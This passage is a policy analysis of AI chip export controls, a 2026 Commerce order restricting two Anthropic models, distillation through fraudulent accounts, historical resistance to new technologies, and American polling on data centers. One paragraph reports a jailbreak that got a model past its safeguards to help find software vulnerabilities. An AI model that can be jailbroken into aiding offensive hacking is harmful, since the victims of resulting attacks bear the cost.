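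Two days later a new rule restricted chip rentals. Until then a Chinese company could legally rent advanced American chips in a data center abroad, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Sellers now need a license to supply any data center, anywhere, that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP in total, the equivalent of about 750 H100s. At 35 percent of their peak speed, that many H100s would take about 14 months to do the computation for pre-training DeepSeek V4-Pro. Sites that share their work over a network count as one data center, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a cluster between buildings.

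The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. An operator that starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit needs a license, and an operator that was already doing so has until mid-February 2027 to get one. Sellers must find out who owns a data center's customers. If the data center can't or won't tell them, BIS presumes the sellers knew about any forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also requires licenses, with some exceptions, for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. It formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

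Congress may go further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would further restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

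### Estimating the effect

In the October 2025 count of known clusters, the United States had 4.7 times as much AI compute as China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites a study that expects a ratio of about 11 if Washington tightens its controls. It also cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei's output could still rise under this forecast if Nvidia's rises much faster. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, such as Cambricon, and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. According to Anthropic, China's output is low partly because its factories can't get the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns and can't yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

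Chinese developers also use American chips that they can't legally import. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. At DePue's price of about $70,000 per Blackwell chip, $2.5 billion would buy about 36,000 chips, many times the 2,000 to 2,500 that he thinks V4-Pro took. Chinese developers also rent chips remotely. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

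The table converts these differences into months of compute growth, again at 4.1-fold a year.

| Difference in compute | Factor | Months of growth |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, known clusters in October 2025 | 4.7 | 13 |
| United States and China, with tighter controls | 11 | 20 |
| China with and without remote access, end of 2026 | 1.33 | 2.4 |
| China with and without remote access, end of 2027 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

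The known difference in compute corresponds to a lag of 13 months, but the best Chinese models trail by only six and a half. Chinese developers may have far more compute than their known clusters provide, or borrowed methods and distillation may make up for about half of the shortage. Losing remote access could also have a larger effect than the table shows. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on rented chips in Southeast Asia, so the loss would affect their best models most.

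It is much harder to estimate what the controls have achieved so far. Their effect on the lag is

lag with controls − lag without controls,

and nobody can observe the lag without controls. Critics point out that the gap has narrowed since the controls began. In January 2025 Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, cited experts who thought China might be only 18 months behind. But a narrow gap is no proof of failure. Suppose the controls added 5 months to the lag, while better Chinese methods and distillation took 16.5 months off it. The lag would still have shrunk from 18 months to 6.5, and without the controls it would now be 1.5.

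If a narrow gap doesn't show that the controls failed, their supporters couldn't use a wide gap to show that the policy succeeded.

Chinese companies' behavior is more informative. They have rented chips abroad and apparently bought smuggled ones, at considerable expense and risk, which would make little sense if domestic chips were as good. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories call compute scarcity a main constraint, and that an executive at a large cloud company described the effect of getting American chips as "huge, really huge." Executives may exaggerate, since a chip shortage is a convenient excuse for a weaker model. But Hampton describes a Chinese laboratory that was developing methods like those behind OpenAI's video generator Sora and lacked the compute to apply them to clips longer than a few seconds. The controls probably slow Chinese developers down,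 but nobody knows by how many months.

Whether controls succeed also depends on their goal. Hampton points out that they might keep China behind the United States without stopping it from reaching a particular dangerous capability. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved every eight to nine months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the necessary compute would have enough after about 28 months without buying another chip, assuming it could still get the better methods.

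The November rule could be a better test than anything so far. It took effect on a known date and should hurt companies that rent compute abroad, such as Moonshot, more than those with their own data centers. If the renters' next models arrive late and the others' don't, lost compute will be the likely reason. However, other restrictions are changing at the same time, and Beijing has promised countermeasures.

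### The order of June 12, 2026

On the evening of June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order, a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either one. The two products use the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards against certain cybersecurity uses, and offered Mythos 5 to a limited group with some of those safeguards removed. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls to restrict a particular frontier model.

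According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards that would get the model to help with tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

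HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* identifies two legal grounds for the controls. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)) on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is § 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which concerns military intelligence in specific countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found some factual basis for the concern, given the models' reported offensive abilities, but considered it unprecedented to require a license on these grounds for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

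Lawyers also questioned whether using a model over the internet is an export at all, since the user receives the model's answers but not its weights. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers whether the government could have controlled the answers instead. Each answer clearly reaches a user, but the letter covered the models and specified no controlled output. In principle, Commerce could also have added the models to its control list. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its authority.

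The government restored access in stages. In late June it let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, which had never been on general sale. On June 30 it lifted the order for both models, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would be available worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions. OpenAI, meanwhile, had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

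Other developers quickly made use of the interruption. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 13 and promoted it as a model that companies anywhere could download and run themselves. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats all three announcements as responses to the order. That is plausible for the advertising and perhaps for the dates, but Z.ai must have begun developing GLM-5.2 before the order.

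The usage data don't show that customers moved because of the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter, but that figure compares late 2024 with 2026, so much of the growth may have come before June. They also mention K2-Think, a model from the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen, but it dates from 2025, before the order. A proper test would compare Fable 5's weekly traffic before and after the interruption with that of models the order didn't affect.

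Many customers could also switch to Opus 4.8 without leaving Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out which of their systems used the suspended models and to record what they used instead. A company that prepares a second supplier may send it no traffic until the next interruption, so some of the damage could go unnoticed for a long time. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and renewed their demands for European AI.

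### Distillation and hidden customers

After lifting the order, the government again left AI companies to decide which customers were a security risk. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* explains why that decision is difficult. The Financial Times had found that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had Singapore subsidiaries that were customers of OpenAI and Google. The Pentagon lists all three as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but selling AI services to their subsidiaries was legal.

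American companies worry that such customers will use their models for distillation. In April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum that treated the distillation of American models as a matter of national security. The memorandum gave the companies' complaint official support, but it couldn't make distillation a crime. In May Anthropic was still asking Congress to clarify that what it calls distillation attacks are illegal. By then the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill on the subject.

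In June Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, almost twice the number of exchanges it had earlier attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together. OpenAI suspended accounts affiliated with Alibaba the same month. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property that could lead to sanctions. The announcement followed speculation that Moonshot had used American companies' work to train Kimi K3.

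The Atlantic Council compares these developers to spyware companies, which set up subsidiaries in other countries when one government restricts their exports. It recommends tracing the ownership of AI resellers and business customers up to their ultimate owners. The November rule requires similar checks for rented chips, but not for access to models.

### For and against tighter controls

In its May paper, Anthropic argues for tighter controls. If the United States and its allies block smuggling, remote access to chips, and distillation, Anthropic thinks they may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It wants democracies to use the lead to set the rules for AI, and expects a large lead to make safety talks with China more productive.

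The 20-month figure in the table falls within Anthropic's range, but it holds only if compute alone determines the lag. If Chinese developers kept making up for half of their compute shortage, as they may be doing now, the lag would be about ten months. Without distillation they would make up for less of it, but they would still have published research and existing open-weight models.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, because Chinese developers sell cheaper alternatives to its models and, it says, copy them. Nvidia has the opposite interest, and Senator Jim Banks said at a December hearing that it had spent $5 million lobbying against his 2025 bill to give American buyers first claim on AI chips. These interests are a reason to check both companies' numbers, but they don't show which side is right.

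Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the chip controls pushed China to build a cheaper, more self-sufficient industry and give its models away. Anthropic replies that Beijing began investing heavily in chips years before the controls and that China still can't match American chips. This reply is convincing about the government's plans, but less so about private companies. DeepSeek adapted its software to Huawei's chips, and a Chinese developer would have had less reason to do that if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

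Graylin and Rosenwasser also see Beijing's reluctance to import the H200 as a sign that China isn't racing to build the most capable AI regardless of its other goals. The import terms reported in August weaken this argument. Most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland, but Chinese companies could presumably still use them there. Beijing may have wanted to protect the market for domestic chips while keeping access to American ones.

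Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because smuggling is widespread, better methods save compute, and countries benefit from using AI widely as well as from building the best model. Its main example of efficiency is DeepSeek, which it says succeeded through better use of memory and synthetic data "rather than access to the most advanced chips." DePue's later evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips for V4 makes this a poor example. Anthropic adds that developers need compute to discover efficient methods, though by Barnett's count about half of the major pre-training innovations required little compute.

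Chatham House supports keeping controls and proposes combining limits on training compute with limits on how people query powerful models and checks on who uses them through the cloud. A developer would find it harder to evade all three than to smuggle chips. But the measures would require countries to cooperate, and Chatham House warned in April that unpredictable American policy was making allies wary of relying on AI they don't control.

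The June order gave them another reason to be wary. Anthropic had asked for restrictions on Chinese developers, but the order cut off customers in allied countries too. A government that wants the world to depend on American AI can't easily keep the power to cut off access without notice. Anthropic's paper doesn't resolve this conflict.

Some critics also argue that controls weaken American chipmakers by reducing their sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might reduce Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, expected no effect on total revenue because so many other customers were waiting. If she is right, the chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent will go into other companies' data centers.

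## How opposition slowed earlier technologies

Domestic opposition can slow the spread of a technology that already works, as it did with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Measuring the delay requires an estimate of how fast the technology would have spread without that opposition.

### How fast a new product spreads

The usual starting point is a model that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. Gan's follower equation describes methods passing between developers, whereas Bass's model describes adoption by users. As Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, set it out, the share F of eventual users who have adopted a product grows at the rate

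dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

The factor 1 − F is the share who haven't adopted yet. Each year roughly a fraction p of them adopt independently, and a further fraction qF adopt because others already have. Solving for the time at which F reaches one half gives

t = ln(2 + q/p)/(p + q).

In the Bass diffusion model, p measures how readily people adopt a product independently, and q measures how strongly existing users influence others to adopt it. *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch* (Albers, 2004) gives averages of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, which it credits to *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990), a study of 213 applications from 15 articles. With these values, half of eventual users adopt within about 6.5 years. If opposition halves q, perhaps because users stop recommending the product, reaching that point takes about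 9.6 years.

The three-year delay depends heavily on p, the rate at which people adopt without imitating others. According to *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of notes on marketing research, published averages for p go as low as 0.0007. At that value and the same q, the rate of imitation, it takes 16.6 years to reach half of the eventual adopters, and halving q adds almost 13 more. Opposition that discourages imitation therefore causes the longest delays for products that few people would try on their own. The estimates of p and q are also unstable. Albers reports that when the observed number of adopters grows by 10 percent, the estimate of q falls by 10 percent on average and that of p rises by 15 percent.

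Opposition can also reduce the number of people who ever adopt a product, or lead a government to ban it temporarily. The table shows the share of the original market that has adopted the product, calculated from Bass's equation with the average values of p and q.

| | After 6 years | After 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opposition | 44% | 97% | 100% |
| Opposition halves q | 27% | 78% | 99% |
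| Opposition lowers the ceiling to 60% | 26% | 58% | 60% |
| A ban covers the first five years | 4% | 81% | 100% |

After six years, nobody could tell from sales alone whether opponents had slowed the product or permanently shrunk its market. The last row assumes that a ban leaves demand unchanged and only delays everything by five years.

A ceiling on adoption can also drop because people stop using a product they have tried. Langrené and colleagues describe a version of the model in which users quit at a steady rate. If a tenth quit each year, the share using the product settles at 76 percent.

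The model leaves out much of what opponents do. It allows only for favorable word of mouth, as Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn note in *The Bass Model*, so halving q only roughly represents the effect of people warning their neighbors. It also reveals little about the period before sales take off. *Innovation Diffusion*, by Muller and Peres, points out that two products can have similar p and q even if one took much longer to get started. Lawsuits and permit disputes mostly fall in that early period, so a curve fitted to sales would miss the delay they cause.

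Slow uptake isn't proof of opposition. The Dvorak keyboard of 1932, which its supporters consider faster than the standard layout, never caught on, although hardly anyone campaigned against it.

### Who resists, and why

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, argues that people harmed by a new technology can seldom beat it in the market, because it is cheaper or better, so they turn to legislation, guild rules or violence. Their success depends largely on whether the government takes their side. Mokyr thinks Britain industrialized early partly because its government usually sided with the inventors.

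In *Barriers to Riches* (2000), Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott focus on groups with legal power over how an industry works, such as a protected company or a union that controls staffing. They argue that, to protect their members' income, these groups block better methods, and that this explains why poor countries don't adopt methods freely available elsewhere.

Calestous Juma's *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016) argues that people also resist new technologies when they expect to lose an identity or a way of life, even if that expectation is mistaken. Juma finds opposition strongest where the benefits seem to go to a few people and the risks to everyone.

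These accounts overlap but differ on who can resist a technology effectively. If Parente and Prescott are right, effective resistance should come from organized groups with income at stake. Juma's account also allows for successful campaigns by people who lose no money.

### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Threshing separates grain from its husks. English farm laborers did it by hand through the winter, and it supplied up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. Because a harvest is threshed only once, farmers would have needed about five times as much wheat to keep all the laborers in this work.

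Riots broke out in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of that year and sent farmers threatening letters signed by a mythical "Captain Swing". *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) used newspaper advertisements for farms and agricultural surveys to identify parishes with threshing machines. Riots occurred in 26.1 percent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of those without one.

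Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared unrest, which would hide part of the machines' effect on riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to estimate that effect. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on lighter soils, and parishes with light and heavy soils had been about equally peaceful before 1830. The resulting estimate is that each additional machine caused 6.4 to 6.6 more riots.

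The figure of 6.5 riots per recorded machine is too large to take literally, since the average parish had 0.3 riots. Of 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine, only 36 had an advertisement for one, so the records miss most machines. If they captured one machine in nine everywhere, the figure would fall to about 0.7 riots per actual machine.

The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where laborers could look for other work. Caprettini and Voth call this comparison suggestive because it doesn't use the soil method. The weaker link fits all three theories, since people who can get another job lose less.

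The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The effect on the machines is less clear. In a policy brief, *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2018) wrote that farmers in riot areas later avoided installing new machines of any kind. They also found that patenting was higher the farther a parish lay from the riots, a pattern absent before 1830. The abstract of their working paper of the same title puts the slowdown at "decades".

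Their 2020 article doesn't repeat these findings in its main text, so the findings deserve caution. The patent result also has another possible explanation. Parishes near manufacturing towns had fewer riots linked to machines, and patenting may have grown fastest around those towns regardless of the riots. Mokyr and two colleagues, quoted in the policy brief, think historians have greatly exaggerated the role of machinery in the riots. The soil evidence counts against this view, but it doesn't show that the rioters delayed mechanization for long.

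### Nuclear power after Chernobyl

Opponents of nuclear power had better-organized allies. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary draft, studied 34 countries with nuclear programs before and after the reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on April 26, 1986. They estimated

yᵢₜ = β · Postₜ + γᵢ + other controls,

where y is the change in the number of operating reactors in country i during year t, Post is 1 after the accident and 0 before, and γ captures lasting differences between countries. The table shows β, the change in the number of reactors each country added per year.

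| | No other controls | Controlling for income | Allowing for each country's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 democracies | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.01 |
| 19 other countries | +0.01 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

Democracies had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985. The first estimate implies that the average democracy went from adding about 0.7 reactors a year to adding roughly none.

However, this is a before-and-after comparison, and Chernobyl wasn't the only thing that changed. Oil prices roughly halved in 1986. Countries that had already built many reactors also needed fewer new ones, much as sales slow in Bass's model when most customers have bought. The democracies had built the most, so they would probably have slowed more than other countries even without Chernobyl.

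The timing also raises doubt, because the study counts reactors in operation and a reactor takes many years to build. American utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1978, and as late as 1996 they were still opening ones they had begun building before the Chernobyl accident. A shortage of new American reactors in the 1990s was therefore largely the result of decisions made before the accident. Chernobyl better explains why orders didn't resume, and it may also have delayed unfinished plants elsewhere. An earlier version of the study, Qian's *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (2023), attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies.

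Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* treats the accident as only one of several causes. The main rival explanation is cost, which had been rising for years before 1986. But cost and opposition are hard to separate. Makarin and colleagues describe how citizens can protest after a plant has been approved, and how regulators add requirements during construction. If this delays a company that has spent $5 billion on a half-finished reactor and pays 8 percent interest, each year of delay costs it $400 million. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that American states with more pro-environmental politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. This fits the idea that opponents raised the cost of nuclear power, since many environmentalists of the period preferred coal, but it doesn't prove it, because such states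 may also differ in wages or in the kind of plant they build.

The cost of two recent American reactors in Georgia rose from an estimated $14 billion to $23 billion, while Chinese reactors took four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion each. Cheaper labor and the experience gained from building reactors steadily must explain some of that difference, so the freedom to protest can't explain all of it.

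Makarin and colleagues argue that the fossil fuel industry turned public fear into policy, which is close to what Parente and Prescott would predict. Before Chernobyl, members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies were no less likely than other members to vote for nuclear power. After the accident they became less likely to, mostly in close votes. Fossil fuel companies' donations also rose by about 40 percent relative to other companies' in the election cycle of the accident, though this estimate is weakly significant.

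The British evidence is easier to interpret, because miners' unions openly sponsored some members of Parliament. After Chernobyl, these members' anti-nuclear speeches increased by 0.13 a month more than other members' did. The average for all members was 0.02 speeches a month. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such change, and the miners' members didn't start talking more about health in general, which suggests that they were defending coal rather than public safety. But Parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, so it isn't known whether the speeches stopped any reactor.

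The fear was real and widespread. In Finland, the share of people with a positive view of nuclear energy fell from 35 to 22 percent after the accident. A later version of the study by Wang, Makarin and Qian reports that the disaster received more news coverage in democracies. Organized groups that stood to lose from a technology probably mattered most where they could use a fear the public already had, as Juma's account would suggest.

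Democracies were less successful at closing the reactors they already had. Because there were few new plants to replace them, utilities ran old reactors past their planned retirement. Makarin and colleagues found that such reactors have more accidents. The opposition has not been permanent either. According to SAN's *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again*, President Trump issued four orders in May 2025 to expand the industry and called for 300 gigawatts of new plants by 2050.

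### Modified crops in Europe and the Americas

Genetically modified crops carry genes that scientists inserted, usually to let the plants survive a weedkiller or resist insects. American farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996, after regulators decided to assess them mostly under existing laws. In 2019 farmers worldwide planted about 190 million hectares of them, including some 72 million in the United States, 53 million in Brazil and 24 million in Argentina. The European Union had just over 0.1 million hectares, nearly all of it insect-resistant maize in Spain.

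The EU approved that maize in 1998. Several member states then said they would block further approvals until there were stricter rules on labeling and tracing ingredients, and the EU approved no new modified crop until 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay. By then the new rules were in force, but approvals for planting remained very rare. In 2015 the EU allowed each country to forbid cultivation on its own territory without having to prove a risk to health or the environment. Seventeen countries and parts of two others opted out.

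The difference in planted area overstates the effect of these rules. Most modified crops are soybeans, maize and cotton, but European farmers grow a lot of wheat and barley, for which American farmers had no modified varieties either. The insect that the approved maize resists is a serious pest in only some parts of Europe. Still, France and Germany grow a lot of maize, and both banned the modified kind after their farmers had begun to plant it, so the law clearly made a difference there.

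The opposition kept genetically modified crops out of European fields and mostly off supermarket shelves, but Europeans still use the technology indirectly because their livestock eat large amounts of imported modified soy.

This case fits Juma's theory better than Parente and Prescott's. The first modified crops mainly benefited seed companies and farmers, while shoppers saw no advantage in them and worried about the risk. Some farmers wanted protection from American imports, but environmental groups and consumers whose incomes were not at stake gave the campaign most of its strength. The case also supports Mokyr's emphasis on government, since the same seeds met little official resistance in the Americas.

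### What lasting opposition had in common

The table compares conditions that might explain why opponents of nuclear power and modified crops achieved more than the rioters of 1830.

| | Threshing machines | Nuclear power | Modified crops in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Thousands of farms | 363 reactors in 1985 | Many fields, but one EU approval per crop variety |
| Official permit | Not needed | Needed, and conditions could change during construction | Needed |
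| Substitute | Hand threshing | Coal and gas | Ordinary seed |
| Opponents | Laborers with little organization | Environmental groups, fossil fuel companies, miners' unions | Environmental groups, consumers, some governments |
| Result | Slower mechanization, on uncertain evidence | Little growth in democracies for decades | Almost no planting, but continued imports |

The need for permits seems to be the main reason opposition slowed some technologies more than others. A laborer who broke a machine risked his life and left the next farm's machine untouched, whereas an objector could legally delay a power station and try again at the next hearing. Campaigns can also concentrate their effort when a technology depends on a few sites, or when a single approval covers every field where a crop is grown. Like power stations, large data centers need permits for a small number of sites, but a model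 that people download needs neither a site nor a permit.

Rejecting a technology is easier when a substitute exists. Utilities that gave up on a reactor could build a gas plant in about two years, so voters who rejected nuclear power didn't have to live without electricity. But a substitute isn't always enough, since the rioters who opposed threshing machines lost even though grain could still be threshed by hand. Organized groups that stood to lose from nuclear power helped the opposition to it, while Europe's campaign against genetically modified crops managed without the backing of a powerful industry. Three cases are too few to show which combination of conditions is enough.

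Lilien and colleagues warn that data on adoption come mostly from products that succeeded, because failures leave few sales records. Historical cases of opposition have the same bias, so they can understate its effect. Suppose opponents stop 20 of 100 technologies before anyone sells them, delay 30 by ten years and have no effect on the other 50. A historian who studies only the 80 that reached the market would find an average delay of 3.75 years and leave out the 20 that opponents stopped entirely.

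The nuclear study has this kind of gap because its sample of 34 countries doesn't include Austria. Austria completed a nuclear power station in the 1970s, but voters narrowly decided in 1978 not to let it open, and the country has never had an operating reactor.

Records can also make opposition seem to succeed more often than it does. People remember the riots of 1830 and the protests against nuclear power because they were large, while a petition that failed to stop a new machine may survive only in a local archive. We therefore can't tell from three famous fights how often opposition works, though they are better evidence of what strong opposition can do.

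## Surveys and experiments on public attitudes to AI

Many pollsters have asked Americans about AI and its data centers since 2025. Most have found that more people oppose a nearby data center than support one, though the share opposed ranges from 34 to 75 percent in polls taken between March and August 2026. Most people who expect AI to harm the country still use it.

### A fast change of opinion

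The climate news outlet Heatmap has polled people several times on whether they would support or oppose a data center near their homes. In September 2025, 43 percent said they would support one and 42 percent said they would oppose it. Opposition rose to 51 percent about six months later and 71 percent three months after that, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds*. It was 75 percent in the poll of August 8–13, 2026, which covered 2,045 registered voters (NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026)).

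Other pollsters found a change in the same direction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the share of Americans opposed to new data centers in their area rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent between June 16 and July 19. The later survey covered 1,320 adult citizens. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, the share of voters comfortable with one nearby fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in 2026, according to a Washington Post poll listed in Alberto's *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (2026).

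Views of AI itself hardly moved in the Annenberg surveys. In the spring, 42 percent expected AI to affect the United States negatively over the next ten years, and in the summer 39 percent did. The summer survey has a margin of error of 3.5 points. If the spring survey had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is

√(3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.9 points.

The 12-point rise in opposition to data centers far exceeds the surveys' margin of error. The 3-point fall in pessimism about AI is within that margin, though opinion of AI could still have shifted by a few points undetected.

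### Why the polls differ so much

Heatmap found 75 percent opposed in August. In the same week, the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,007 adults with ITIF, a technology policy think tank, and found 46 percent opposed. ITIF published the results as *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). Opinion can't have changed that much within days, so the difference must come mostly from the questions and the samples.

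The table lists polls about a data center near the respondent. The last column is calculated from the others and excludes respondents who didn't take a side.

| Poll, 2026 | Respondents | Oppose | Support | Opposed among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | About 1,000 adults | 71% | About 25% | About 74% |
| Milltown Partners, May | 6,872 registered voters | 34% | 38% | 47% |
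| Annenberg, June and July | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| Public First, August | 2,007 adults | 46% | 26% | 64% |
| Heatmap, August | 2,045 registered voters | 75% | At most 25% | At least 75% |
| Pew, August | 10,548 adults | 60% "not too" or "not at all" comfortable | 26% at least somewhat comfortable | 70% |

Much of the variation comes from how easily people could avoid taking a side. In the Annenberg survey, 25 percent said they neither supported nor opposed a data center, while in Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* only about 4 percent took no side. If Annenberg's 25 percent had split evenly, opposition would have been about 73 percent, close to Gallup's 71. The same adjustment raises Public First's figure to 60 percent, still 15 points from Heatmap's.

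Sampling may explain some of the rest. Heatmap's pollster texted voters a link to the survey, and people who care about data centers may be more likely both to follow the link and to oppose data centers. Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) shows that in August, 73 percent of people who had heard a lot about data centers were uncomfortable with having one nearby, compared with 66 percent of those who had heard a little. Twelve percent of adults had not heard of data centers at all.

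People also oppose data centers more when the proposed site is closer to home. In April, Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found that fewer than four in ten of 2,702 registered voters supported building data centers in the country. Alberto reports that only about a quarter supported one in their own community and 65 percent opposed it, while about 74 percent opposed one near their home. These answers came from the same survey, so differences between samples can't explain the gaps.

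Pollsters also describe data centers in different ways. Napolitan News Service (2026) first told respondents that data centers power the internet used for remote work, education, telehealth and streaming. It found 16 percent strongly in favor of one in their community. Gallup, which asked about data centers for AI, found 7 percent. Napolitan polled registered voters and Gallup polled all adults, so the description may not explain the whole gap.

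The same survey answers can support opposite headlines. For ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), Morning Consult asked 2,202 registered voters in July to choose between views of data centers. Fourteen percent wanted communities to support construction, 42 percent saw benefits but wanted stronger rules, and 29 percent wanted communities to limit construction because the costs were too high. So 56 percent thought data centers bring benefits, and 71 percent wanted stronger rules or limits.

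Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI companies, is the only pollster in the table to find more support than opposition. The date doesn't explain this, because Gallup and Change Research had both found large majorities opposed in the two months before. Chance doesn't explain it either, because the poll had almost 7,000 respondents. But nearly half of the same respondents supported a temporary ban on data center construction, and only 16 percent opposed it, according to Axios (2026). A voter could want a national pause and still accept a local data center on good terms, but it is hard to see why so many more would do so in this poll than in the others. The poll is weak evidence against the five unfavorable results, because it is a single result from a firm with AI clients.

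### Is it the building or the AI?

In its March survey, Gallup used nearly the same wording to ask about data centers and nuclear power plants. Seventy-one percent opposed a data center in their area, and 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001. Data centers carry no risk of a meltdown, so some people may be objecting to what the centers are used for.

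Public First found that more Americans supported than opposed building data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage (42 to 24 percent), but they were about evenly divided on data centers for training AI models (31 to 33 percent). The University of Virginia's National Security Institute ran a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judged the other facilities by their advantages and drawbacks, but judged the whole AI industry when they considered a data center.

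Opponents of AI data centers mostly give reasons other than AI itself. When Gallup asked them in April to explain their position in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources, chiefly water and energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Concerns about AI made up most of the rest. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports that in a New York Times and Siena University poll from early September, 32 percent named water or the environment as their biggest worry and 18 percent named a general distrust or dislike of AI. People may mention water because it sounds more reasonable than a dislike of AI.

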